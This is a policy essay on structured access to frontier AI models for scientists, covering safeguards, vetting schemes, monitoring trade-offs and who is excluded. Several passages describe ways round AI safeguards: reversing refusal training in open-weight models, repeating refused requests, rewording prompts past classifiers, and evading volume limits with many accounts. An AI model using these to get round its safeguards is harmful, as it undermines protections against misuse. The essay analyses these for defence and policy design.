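Restrictions on closed models would stay effective for longer if open-weight models had safeguards of their own. Most existing safeguards don't work once people can download the model. AISI notes that monitoring, classifiers and account bans all require control over access to the model. Developers can still train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but people who download it can often reverse that training easily.

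Many people don't need to remove an open-weight model's safeguards to misuse it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just repeated the request.

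Hosting companies could replace some of the lost safeguards. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people pay a host to run them, as Constantinides and Quick did for their comparison. A host could screen requests with a classifier, much as Anthropic does. Screening would stop some careless users, but a well-funded group could rent servers and run its own copy.

Governments can also test a model before its developer publishes the parameters. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its parameters by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was much worse at hacking than the newest closed models. Eleven days is long enough for a quick check like that, but far too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's. American and British testing bodies also can't make a Chinese company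 delay publication.

A more durable safeguard is to leave hazardous material out of the training data. A model trained without papers on a dangerous virus will contain much less information about it, and removing the model's refusals won't restore that information. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that some developers of open-weight biology models already do this.

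Filtering, like blocking, should work much better on knowledge than on general research skill. A developer can find the papers about a virus and delete them from the training data, but a model can learn troubleshooting from almost any subject, including car repair. To remove that skill, the developer would have to delete most of the data that makes the model useful.

A skilled model can also make up for missing knowledge. The models in Constantinides and Quick's comparison looked up papers before answering, and a model trained on filtered data could do the same for anything in the public literature. Filtering therefore protects best when the missing material is hard to get, which is one reason to control the most dangerous datasets as well.

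The research skill that remains could help someone undo the filtering. Scientists have already retrained an open genome model on the kind of viral data its developers left out, and GovAI warns that AI agents can now help people remove such safeguards. A group without those scientists' expertise might therefore be able to do the same retraining with help from a general model that is good at research.

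## What lies between full release and withholding a model?

A developer can let others use a model without publishing its parameters, an approach called structured access. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, credit the idea to a 2022 paper by Toby Shevlane. He proposed offering models through interfaces that let the developer enforce rules, watch for misuse and cut off users' access.

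The table lists eight options for a model that is very good at research, starting with the one that withholds least. It compares their effects on the student with the tomato DNA, a biologist who wants the model to spend two days designing proteins, and someone the company banned last week.

| Option | The student | The biologist | The banned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release with logging** | Full help | Full help | Opens a new account |
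| **Classifier with fallback** | Full help, unless the classifier makes a mistake | A weaker model | Opens a new account and meets the same classifier |
| **Limits on autonomy or volume** | Full help | Has to work in short sessions | Opens several accounts |
| **Verified identity** | Full help after an identity check | Full help after an identity check | Has to borrow an identity |
| **Trusted access for institutions** | Depends on the university | Depends on the employer | Needs a job at an approved institution |
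| **Approval of single projects** | Probably a weaker model | Full help on the approved project | Has to disguise a project |
| **Staged preview** | Waits | Waits, unless the company picks the laboratory | Waits |
| **Internal use only** | No access | No access | Has to steal the model or work for the developer |

Companies usually combine several of these, because each has weaknesses that another can cover.

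### Logging, classifiers and limits

With logging alone, everyone gets the full model, and the company looks for misuse in its records afterwards. This works best against projects that take many requests. The bird flu researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude left a long record, but someone who needs a single answer will have it before the company checks.

Logs can also help with dangers that nobody has anticipated. A classifier blocks only what its designers thought of, but once someone recognises a new danger, a company with logs can find out who was working on it, as far back as its logs go. According to Anthropic's product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, using the model requires 30 days of data retention by default. A company that deleted everything after 30 days could not search January's requests for a danger that biologists recognised in March.

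Classifiers with a fallback, like those on Fable 5, act before the model answers. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from a consultancy that advises life-science companies, reports that Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2% of the hazardous prompts in a SecureBio test. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5.8% chance of getting through, someone who tried 12 versions would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending accounts after three blocked requests would cut that chance to 16%. Rewordings aren't really independent, but the example shows why classifiers work better with logging.

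A fallback can also spoil an experiment. Suppose a scientist asks Fable to label 1,000 records, and a classifier sends 30 of them to Opus 5. Any difference between those 30 and the rest may then reflect the change of model rather than the data. IntuitionLabs advises laboratories to record which model answered each request.

Limits on autonomy or volume restrict how long a model can work alone, how many copies can run at once, or how much computing a customer can buy. They are unusually well suited to concerns about general research ability because the company doesn't have to recognise which subjects are dangerous. The attack on HAWK cost about $100,000. A cap of $1,000 a month would stretch a project of that size to more than eight years without affecting a student's use.

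Legitimate projects can be large too. Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each protein target, and spending the full amount would take ten months under the same cap. The cap would also need regular adjustment, since a dollar buys more research as models become more efficient.

Another limit is to require a person to approve each step the model takes. This could stop a model that has misunderstood its task or is doing something its user doesn't want, but it does little against a user who wants a harmful result and will approve every step.

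People can get around volume limits by opening more accounts. A hundred accounts, each with a $1,000 monthly cap, could finish a $100,000 project in a month. This is a realistic worry because Anthropic says people who copy its models' abilities by collecting the models' answers often use thousands of fake accounts. A volume limit therefore needs some check on who is behind each account.

### Verified identity

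An identity check makes it harder for one person to pose as many people, or to return under a new name after a ban. It would have helped with the platform operator who returned within days after Anthropic banned their accounts in May.

Verifying a customer's identity doesn't reveal what they intend, and a verified customer can pass on requests for others. Checking documents would make it harder for users to hide their location, as the scientists in Anthropic's misuse cases did, but a willing American reseller could still pass the check.

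Anthropic already verifies some scientists for a different purpose. In August it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to academic and non-profit laboratories. Only the scientist who leads a laboratory (the principal investigator) or someone equivalent can apply, but they can then add their researchers. One check can therefore cover a whole laboratory, although Anthropic has to rely on the investigator's judgement about everyone else. These subscriptions don't unlock Fable for professional biology.

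### Trusted access for institutions

Anthropic and OpenAI run several programmes that give vetted users more help than the public gets. None of them is triggered by a model's general research ability, but they show how a company might administer access tiers based on it.

| Programme | Who can get in | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| **Life Sciences Verification Program** (Anthropic) | Vetted life scientists | Mythos models, with safeguards designed for professional research |
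| **Cyber Verification Program** (Anthropic) | Vetted security teams | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser cybersecurity safeguards |
| **Trusted Access for Biology Research** (OpenAI) | Vetted organisations | OpenAI's mainline models for approved biology work |
| **Life Science Research Special Access Program** (OpenAI) | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects |
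| **GPT-Rosalind** (OpenAI) | At launch, qualified American companies | A separate life-science model |

Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The programme loosens only the life-science safeguards. Anthropic said in August that it had enrolled its first participants, without saying how many. In early September the programme was an invitation-only trial, according to IntuitionLabs, and Anthropic's Mythos models were available only to a set of American organisations. By November Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply.

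The benefit of admission depends heavily on the researcher's field. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. A physicist would therefore gain almost nothing from joining, but a biologist would gain much more because Fable sends professional biology requests to the older Opus 5.

A useful middle step may be for Anthropic to give many biologists access to a version of Opus 5.5 with lighter safeguards and reserve Mythos 5.2 for a smaller group. On a protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%. If this test is representative, the larger group would lose very little capability, but a single test may not be representative.

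OpenAI explains its checks in more detail. The application form, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, asks for proof of the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The proposed research must fit the institution's mission, so a university developing vaccines would have an easier case than a logistics company that suddenly wanted to. The institution also has to confirm that it has:

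- a way for staff to report misconduct, such as an anonymous channel
- basic controls on insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate
- a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme

If the institution suspects misuse or a stolen account, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching, so the programme isn't only for elite laboratories. Much of the evidence comes from the applicant, although OpenAI can demand more documents before or after approval. This vetting should stop a fake company more reliably than a real one that hides its purpose.

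OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a more selective arrangement, in which OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety, security and plans before granting access. Its models give approved institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still refuse to help with weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that its ordinary safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

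GPT-Rosalind is for organisations that need OpenAI's strongest biological abilities. Its first partners included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. It can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. At launch it beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, which tests skills such as reviewing literature and designing protocols. A laboratory without access to Rosalind would therefore have lost little or nothing on the other five. OpenAI has since given some biodefence developers and allied governments access to the model.

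### Approval of single projects

Trusted access usually covers an institution for as long as it follows the rules. A company could instead approve each project separately, which would stop a trusted laboratory from quietly switching from harmless to dangerous work.

Anthropic does something similar when it gives scientists free credits worth up to $50,000 per project. The programme's published rules require a biosecurity assessment of every application. Anthropic uses the assessment to decide who gets free credits, but the same step could also help decide who can use a restricted model. OpenAI's biology terms are a partial version of this approach, because they limit customers to the kinds of research described in their applications.

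The main drawback of requiring approval for each research question is delay, because research often changes direction. If a laboratory changes its question four times a year and each approval takes three weeks, it spends 12 weeks of the year waiting. A broader approval would avoid most of that delay, but it would also let a laboratory move further from its original purpose.

Reviewers also have to rely on what applicants tell them. The scientist who used Claude to redesign toxins left the toxins' names out of progress reports. Someone willing to do that could write an equally vague application. A model that is very good at research can also help write the application, just as Opus 5 drafted the poxvirus grant proposal.

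### Staged previews and internal use

In a staged preview, a company gives a model to a few users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 first to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic has also extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

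A preview reveals common problems much better than rare ones. If one user in 100,000 would find a new dangerous use for a model, a preview with 1,000 typical users has only about a 1% chance of including such a user. The real chance is probably lower, because companies choose preview users they trust. A preview does give defenders time to work before general release, but one with no end date becomes trusted access without published rules.

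The most restrictive middle option is for the developer to use the model only in-house. Outsiders then can't misuse the model unless they steal it, and the public can still benefit from what the developer does with it. Anthropic, for example, has begun its own drug discovery programmes, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. But the developer then decides which diseases its best model is used to study.

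Restricting a model to internal use leaves other dangers in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states in its table of contents that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through the company's own use than through outside use. If that is right, withholding the model from customers doesn't address the larger part of this risk. It also wouldn't slow automated AI research, which takes place inside the company.

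"Internal" use of a model can also include contractors. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. That doesn't mean any contractor asked for dangerous help, but a company that exempts a group from its safeguards needs another way to monitor that group, whether its members are contractors or vetted scientists.

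### The arithmetic of vetting

Suppose 100,000 scientists apply for access to a restricted model, and ten of them want to cause harm. Suppose also that the company's check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. It would stop nine malicious applicants and turn away about 5,000 honest scientists, or about 555 for each malicious applicant stopped.

These numbers are invented, and the real rate of wrongful rejection might be much lower. The FBI restricts about one in 177 of the people it assesses for access to dangerous pathogens and toxins, which would be about 565 out of 100,000.

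Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the nine would have done. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people, stopping them would save 900 lives on average. If they could use an open-weight model instead, and nine-tenths of the danger remained, it would save 90. But a scientist in the earlier example lost 1.2 months of work over six months with a permitted model, so 5,000 such scientists would lose 500 years of work.

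The company can turn away fewer honest scientists if it keeps checking users after admitting them. Suppose a lighter check catches half of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 0.5% of the honest ones. Monitoring then flags 80% of the malicious users who got in and 1% of the honest ones. Reviewers clear 95% of the flagged honest users and, optimistically, none of the flagged malicious ones. The table compares this design with others. The appeal process in the table readmits 80% of the honest scientists and 10% of the malicious applicants whom the strict check rejected.

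| Design | Malicious users stopped at entry | Stopped later | Never stopped | Honest scientists shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict check | 9 | 0 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Strict check with appeals | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Light check with monitoring | 5 | 4 | 1 | 550 |
| Monitoring alone | 0 | 8 | 2 | 50 |

The light check with monitoring stops as many malicious people as the strict check and shuts out about a ninth as many honest scientists. However, four of the nine malicious people it stops get some help before the company catches them. That may not matter much for a project that takes months, but it matters more for short tasks like the poxvirus proposal, which took Opus 5 only about an hour.

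Monitoring also gives reviewers a hard job. They would see about 1,000 flagged accounts, four of which would belong to malicious users. After clearing a few hundred innocent scientists, a reviewer might start to clear everyone. Monitoring would also interrupt the work of about 945 honest scientists until a reviewer cleared them.

Staffing helps explain why companies prefer to vet institutions rather than individuals. If each application takes two hours to review, 25 reviewers working 1,600 hours a year would need five years to vet 100,000 scientists. If those scientists worked at 2,000 institutions and each institution took 20 hours to vet, the reviewers would finish in a year.

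A malicious scientist at a respectable institution would pass the faster method. Anthropic's five misuse cases all involved working scientists, who might well have passed a check of scientific credentials alone. It is therefore generous to assume that any entry check catches 90% of malicious applicants.

### Letting research ability set the tier

General research ability could determine how a company offers a model rather than whether it offers one. Toh and Jain, whose paper comes from the SAFE AI Foundation, propose three tiers that could be adapted for this:

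1. **AI for Learning** covers deliberately limited models that anyone can use anonymously or download.
2. **AI for Exploration** covers stronger models for research and development. Users register, and the checks become stricter as the models improve.
3. **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the strongest systems, which only vetted organisations can use, with full records and no public parameters.

Evaluators would rate a system from 1 to 3 on each of four factors: its capability, its autonomy, the danger of its field, and its intended use and safety record taken together. The highest rating would set the tier.

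The table applies this rule to one model that is very good at research but has passed its hazard tests. The ratings are illustrative.

| How the company offers the model | Capability | Autonomy | Field | Use and safety | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only, for teaching | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| Conversation only, for research | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **2** |
| Conversation only, for designing biological molecules | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | **3** |
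| Working alone for days | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | **3** |

Toh and Jain want hazard tests to count most when evaluators decide whether a model's capability belongs in Tier 2 or Tier 3. A model that is very strong at science but whose hazard tests raise no concerns would therefore probably be placed in Tier 2 for capability. They also rate autonomy on a scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create further agents or change how it is deployed. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2.

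Almost every leading model of late 2026 can work alone for long periods, so rating models by the most they can do would put nearly all of them in Tier 3, which is the threshold problem again. Rating each deployment separately largely avoids this, because the same model can be in Tier 2 as a conversation partner and in Tier 3 as an independent researcher.

A company could go further and use a model's research score to decide how much autonomy each kind of user gets. If the model scored below a threshold, anyone could run it for as long as they liked. If it scored above, anonymous users would be limited to conversations and short tasks, people with verified identities could run it for a day, and approved institutions could run many copies for weeks. The student would keep full access throughout. If the company set the threshold too low, a biologist with a harmless project would have to fill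 in a form. That would be annoying, but much better than losing the model.

This arrangement would make it harder to run something like a whole research team of AI agents, which is close to what people who make the precautionary argument fear. But a patient group could still bring its failed experiments to the model one conversation at a time. In the five-stage example, that kind of help raised the chance of success at every stage.

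Taking the highest of four ratings also makes false alarms more common. If each rating had an independent 10% chance of wrongly putting a harmless system in Tier 3, about 34% of harmless systems would end up there. Evaluators could require two high ratings instead of one, but then they might miss a system with a single serious danger.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

Vetting protects the public only while approved people control their own accounts. If each account had a 0.2% chance of being stolen in a year, an institution with 20 users would have about a 4% chance of losing at least one, and an institution with 500 users would have about a 63% chance. A short list of users is therefore a safeguard, and so is OpenAI's rule about reporting problems within 24 hours.

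Insiders are harder to guard against because they have legitimate access. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would have had a good work reason to ask a model about anthrax. OpenAI's requirement for a named overseer at least gives colleagues someone to tell when a scientist's requests don't match their job.

An overseer employed by the institution doesn't help if the institution itself is running the dangerous project. The overseer might know as little about the project's purpose as most of the scientists in Biopreparat did. To defend against a whole institution, someone outside it has to see at least part of what its scientists are asking the model.

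### Unpublished research

Scientists may not want an outsider to see that much of their unpublished work, which might include an unpatented drug. Anthropic also has its own drug programmes now, so it may be working on the same diseases as its customers. The Copenhagen biologist in the enzyme dispute stopped using Claude over a similar worry.

Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers store their prompts and the model's answers on cloud systems they control, and automated monitoring checks the data there. By default, the customer carries out any human review. Anthropic began introducing the system in stages this autumn. Until it is available, some members of the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos 5.2 without Anthropic keeping their data, but the product page doesn't mention a similar exception for life scientists.

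Having a customer's own staff review suspicious requests is a good solution for an honest drug company that worries about leaks, but it is weaker against an institution with something to hide. A compromise would be for the customer to handle ordinary alerts while the most serious ones go to an independent reviewer with a duty of confidentiality.

Customer-held storage also doesn't protect what scientists write in their applications. A detailed project description helps reviewers judge the project's risks, but it lets the AI company see what the laboratory hopes to discover.

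### Company discretion

OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend or end access without a refund if it considers this necessary, "in its sole discretion," for safety, security or its own business. It can change the terms by posting a new version. The rules for Anthropic's free credits make its judging decisions "final and binding." A company needs to act quickly when it suspects an attack, but these terms would also let it cut off a laboratory mid-project without giving a convincing reason.

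Government involvement doesn't necessarily prevent favouritism in who gets access to a model. The US government helped set up Anthropic's life-science programme and has coordinated with Anthropic on which Glasswing partners can use Mythos 5. Officials can restrain a company that favours its own customers, but they can also favour institutions they like.

Toh and Jain propose that independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, certify each system's tier. An international standards body would publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier models concentrates power and that some developers will publish their parameters anyway.

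Their proposal focuses more on the rules for each tier than on individual refusals, so scientists would still need somewhere to appeal. An independent evaluator might also be too cautious, because one attack by an approved user would attract far more attention than 1,000 wrongful refusals. Regularly publishing waiting times and the number of applications, refusals and successful appeals would make excessive caution easier to notice. The FBI already publishes how many people it has assessed and restricted, so AI companies could publish at least those figures for their own applicants.

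## Who loses access when scientists must be vetted?

Vetting mostly shuts out scientists without a large, well-run institution behind them. Students, independent researchers, small companies and universities in poorer countries often can't meet AI companies' conditions, however harmless their work is. Nobody seems to have measured the effect, so the best evidence is the companies' own rules.

Some of these rules set eligibility for discounts, and others for less restricted models. A physicist who doesn't qualify for a discount can still pay full price for Claude, but a biologist who fails the vetting for Mythos 5.2 can't buy it.

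### How ordinary conditions sort scientists

A rich university can meet all the usual conditions more easily than a poor one, even though none of them concerns wealth. A contract needs someone with the authority to sign it and, usually, a lawyer to read it. OpenAI's biology terms require a customer to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if anyone uses the customer's access in breach of the rules. A small institute may decide not to take that risk, which a drug company can insure against.

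OpenAI's *Request access* form for GPT-Rosalind asks for "enterprise-grade" security as well as the named overseer and insider controls that OpenAI's biology terms require. A university with a biosafety office probably employs most of the people it needs to meet these requirements, while a two-person start-up would have to appoint one founder to oversee the other.

Other conditions depend on seniority or paperwork. If only a principal investigator can apply, the student with the tomato DNA needs a supervisor with the time and interest to apply. Companies often check identity through an institutional email address, which is a problem for scientists who use personal accounts because their university's email is unreliable.

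The conditions can also compound. Suppose there are five, and 95% of scientists at rich universities can meet each one, but only 60% of those at poor universities can. If the conditions are independent, 77% of the first group qualify and only 8% of the second. They probably aren't independent, because a university without a lawyer is likely to lack a security team too. But even if the same 60% meet every condition, 40% of scientists at poor universities don't qualify.

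These conditions are only weak evidence of good intentions. The army laboratory that employed Bruce Ivins would have met nearly all of them. The conditions do help by giving the company someone to call about strange activity on an account, but a poor university could also provide a contact.

For now, vetting mainly affects biologists and computer security researchers. If companies based access tiers on a model's general research ability, chemists, physicists and ecologists would need vetting too, and few ecology departments have anyone who watches for insider threats.

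### What the published rules exclude

The table covers the main programmes for scientists whose rules are public.

| Programme | What it offers | Who can apply | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Team plan for scientists** | Free or discounted seats | Principal investigators at accredited universities and non-profit institutes | Students applying alone, independent researchers, all companies |
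| **AI for Science** (Anthropic) | Free credits | Adult researchers in most countries | Residents of nine countries and parts of Ukraine |
| **ChatGPT for Academic Researchers** | Three free seats | Faculty and postdocs who have published in the past three years | Students applying alone, independent researchers, companies |
| **GPT-Rosalind, academic plan** | OpenAI's life-science model | Lab leaders at American universities | Universities everywhere else |
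| **GPT-Rosalind, institutional access** | The same model, with more ways to use it | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | Individuals, and institutions without the required controls |
| **Life Science Research Special Access Program** (OpenAI) | More detailed answers on dual-use biology | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Anyone who isn't already a customer |
| **Rosalind Biodefense Program** | Free use of GPT-Rosalind | Academic, non-profit, government-linked and smaller company teams with a defensive project | Scientists working on anything else |

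The rules for the strongest biology models have loosened since spring. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April for American customers only and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in June (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). But the academic plan still covers only American universities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. A laboratory in Nairobi would need an Enterprise or Business agreement, while one at an American university can request access through its lead scientist.

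OpenAI warns that approval for one university laboratory doesn't cover every other laboratory or department with the same email domain.

Anthropic's Mythos models also went to American organisations first, though Anthropic said in September that it was working with the US government to add international partners. On the current sign-up page, *Claude Mythos access*, Anthropic invites people to check whether their organisation may be eligible, which is discouraging for a scientist who doesn't belong to one.

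OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* has the most generous entry rules. It is open to small companies and non-profits, and it covers unglamorous work such as disease surveillance. But applicants must write a full proposal, and OpenAI says it receives too many to give detailed feedback on those it rejects. Teams that have never written such a proposal would benefit most from that feedback.

### What is known about poorer countries

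There is little public evidence about how scientists in Africa, South Asia and Latin America use frontier models. OpenAI estimates that 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, but its announcement, *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, doesn't break that figure down by country.

The best clue comes from paywalls, an older kind of restriction. *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025) includes a survey of 376 researchers in 76 countries about access to papers and data. Those in richer countries tended to describe barriers as an occasional nuisance, and one in the Netherlands said their university could buy whatever they needed. Those in poorer countries described barriers as persistent. This suggests that a rule that barely affects some scientists can seriously hinder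 others, though it doesn't show that AI restrictions have the same effect.

Price also affects access. In 2023 the Indian government set its standard fellowship for new doctoral researchers at 37,000 rupees a month, or roughly $400. A $20 monthly subscription takes 5% of that, and a $100 one takes a quarter.

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) warn that checks of whether a user is legitimate often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Their evidence comes from interviews with experts and the experience of companies that sell DNA, rather than a count of rejected applicants.

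AI companies could use their own records to compare approval rates and waiting times across countries. Richer universities may submit stronger applications, so a better test would be to send reviewers applications that differ only in the institution's name and country.

It is also unclear whether a poorly funded laboratory loses more or less than a rich one when it can't use the best model. A model can't supply missing equipment, which limits the loss. But an imported enzyme can take weeks to arrive, so a failed experiment can cause a longer delay, and there may be no experienced colleague nearby to ask about it. Good troubleshooting advice could therefore be worth more to a poorly funded laboratory than to one at Stanford.

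UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on Open Science, which 193 countries adopted, allows restrictions on access to scientific knowledge for national security reasons, but only if they are proportionate and justified. It predates current AI models and mainly covers publications, data and software.

### The free seats

On August 27, 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 scientists a year of Claude at reduced prices. Standard seats, normally $20 a month, are free. Premium seats, which have five times the usage, cost $15 a month, down from $100. A laboratory with ten premium seats would pay $1,800 for the year instead of $12,000.

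This offer is valuable to those who get it, and the check is light. Anthropic says it reviews most applications within about a week. But UNESCO counted roughly 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, so 10,000 seats cover about one in 900. If every laboratory took the maximum of 25, 400 laboratories would fill the programme. Anthropic does intend to extend it well beyond the first 10,000 seats.

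Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) excludes companies and contract research organisations, including small ones. Applicants must be in a region where Anthropic offers the plan and must have a valid payment method, even for free seats. The payment requirement could exclude laboratories in countries that restrict foreign-currency payments. After 12 months, the subscription renews at the price at that time unless the laboratory cancels.

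Free credits are open to more people than free seats. Anthropic says any researcher can apply, so an independent mathematician who can't get a seat might still get credits. However, Anthropic's rules exclude legal residents of Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria, as well as Crimea and the Russian-controlled parts of Donetsk and Luhansk. The exclusion depends on legal residence rather than nationality, so a Sudanese scientist who has settled in Kenya could apply.

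Free seats also help biologists and chemists less. At launch, Anthropic limited their professional research to its Opus models, while a physicist with the same free seat could use Fable. The programme therefore reduces inequality caused by price but not by vetting, so a biologist in Dhaka with a free seat still gets a weaker model than an approved biologist in Boston.

OpenAI plans a larger offer, with free access for 100,000 researchers through 2027. It says it doesn't want the gains from the best models to go only to rich laboratories and a handful of firms. But it opened the initial programme only to selected universities with "a high level of research activity," which favours universities that already have money for research. A new university would have to become productive without the tool before it could qualify.

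Students couldn't apply to that programme themselves but could join if an approved researcher invited them, according to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes the current version, which gives each approved researcher two seats to share instead of four. But researchers can now share them with people at other academic institutions, which might help a collaborator whose own university would never have qualified.

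### Asking less of people who use a hosted model

Carter and Butchello propose matching the check to a tool's risk and how people use it. A scientist who uses a tool on the developer's servers would face a lighter check than one who downloads it, because the developer can still see what the scientist does.

To use a hosted tool of medium risk, a person would need a working email address or phone number and a connection to a relevant institution or group. For the riskiest hosted tools, they would also have to confirm their identity, perhaps on a video call, show some connection to the scientific community and give a reason for needing the tool. Only people who wanted to download the riskiest tools would have to document a specific project.

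At several points in this check, a reasonable explanation can replace a formal credential. An independent researcher who has given two conference talks might pass it for even the riskiest hosted tools, but couldn't get GPT-Rosalind without an organisation.

The obvious weakness is that a competent liar can also give a reasonable explanation. Logging reduces this risk, and a company could start unfamiliar users on short sessions and small budgets. Carter and Butchello designed the scheme for specialised biology tools, and a general model that can plan and troubleshoot a whole project might justify a stricter check.

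### Letting funders and regional bodies vouch

A research funder has already read its scientists' proposals and checked their institutions, and it can stop their grants. Anthropic has started to work through such organisations. Its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) names 20 partners in the free-credit programme. Separately, Anthropic's four-year, $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation includes credits and covers partners in developing countries, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million*. Neither arrangement gives scientists access to restricted biology, but the same relationships could support vetting.

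If funders did the vetting, they would leave out scientists they don't fund, including those who study diseases that no large foundation prioritizes. A regional body could cover more of them. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, already trains and certifies biosafety specialists. It could also run a shared compliance office, so that 20 small universities wouldn't each need someone to manage insider threats.

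An attacker could apply through whichever vetting body checks least. Suppose nine bodies catch 90% of malicious applicants and a tenth catches half. Attackers who know this will choose the tenth, so the system will catch only half of them. A government that runs a secret weapons programme could also pressure a regional body to approve its scientists.

An AI company could respond by auditing each body and letting new ones vouch only for limited access at first, while still monitoring the accounts itself. Audits wouldn't reliably expose a government determined to deceive everyone, but the present system of vetting single institutions has the same problem.

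### Sponsorship by a partner university

A vetted university could sponsor collaborators elsewhere. OpenAI's free seats now allow this on a small scale, but its rules for GPT-Rosalind limit approved use to internal work by authorised staff and forbid customers from giving outside users access through a product or service.

That rule makes sense because a sponsor that forwarded requests would hide where they came from, as a reseller and a shared platform did with some requests in Anthropic's misuse cases. The sponsor could avoid this by giving each collaborator a named account, so that the company could see who was asking and from where.

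OpenAI's liability terms would still make sponsors cautious. A university that has to pay for a collaborator's misuse will probably sponsor people it knows well, which favours scientists who studied abroad. The sponsor would also gain power over the research, since a collaborator who disagreed about the project or the order of authors could lose access to the model.

### Journal access as a model

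Research4Life, a partnership of United Nations agencies, universities and publishers, gives institutions in poorer countries free or cheap access to journals. Eligibility depends mainly on the country, so a university doesn't have to prove that it deserves help.

The scheme also shows the drawbacks of relying on companies' generosity. India doesn't qualify, despite having many poorly funded universities. In 2011 several publishers withdrew free access in Bangladesh, where they had begun to sell subscriptions, and restored it only after protests. An AI company could withdraw access just as quickly, and a government could force it to, as the June 2026 controls on foreign users of Claude showed.

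The scheme would be far too loose for vetting people. A country's income doesn't show what a particular user intends, and an account with a powerful model is more dangerous to share than a journal password. But a company could copy only the pricing, basing what a laboratory pays on national income and using a separate check to decide which safeguards apply to it.

### Shared public computing

Governments and funders could run models for scientists who can't afford the hardware. The Indian government already subsidises computing for researchers and start-ups. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for hosting when developers of biology tools manage access responsibly. They point out that a free download is of little use to someone without the computers or skills to run it.

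A public service that offered strong open-weight models might attract people whom commercial companies had banned. But it could screen requests and keep logs, as those companies do. Anyone who wanted to avoid all screening could already rent a server and run the same model, so a monitored public service would add little risk.

Public computing centres would do more for scientists who can't afford AI than for those who can't pass vetting. A centre can't host Mythos 5.2 without Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic would presumably want to know who was using it. A biologist who couldn't pass vetting would get a good open-weight model there, which may be enough for everyday questions but would probably be months behind the model that approved laboratories use.
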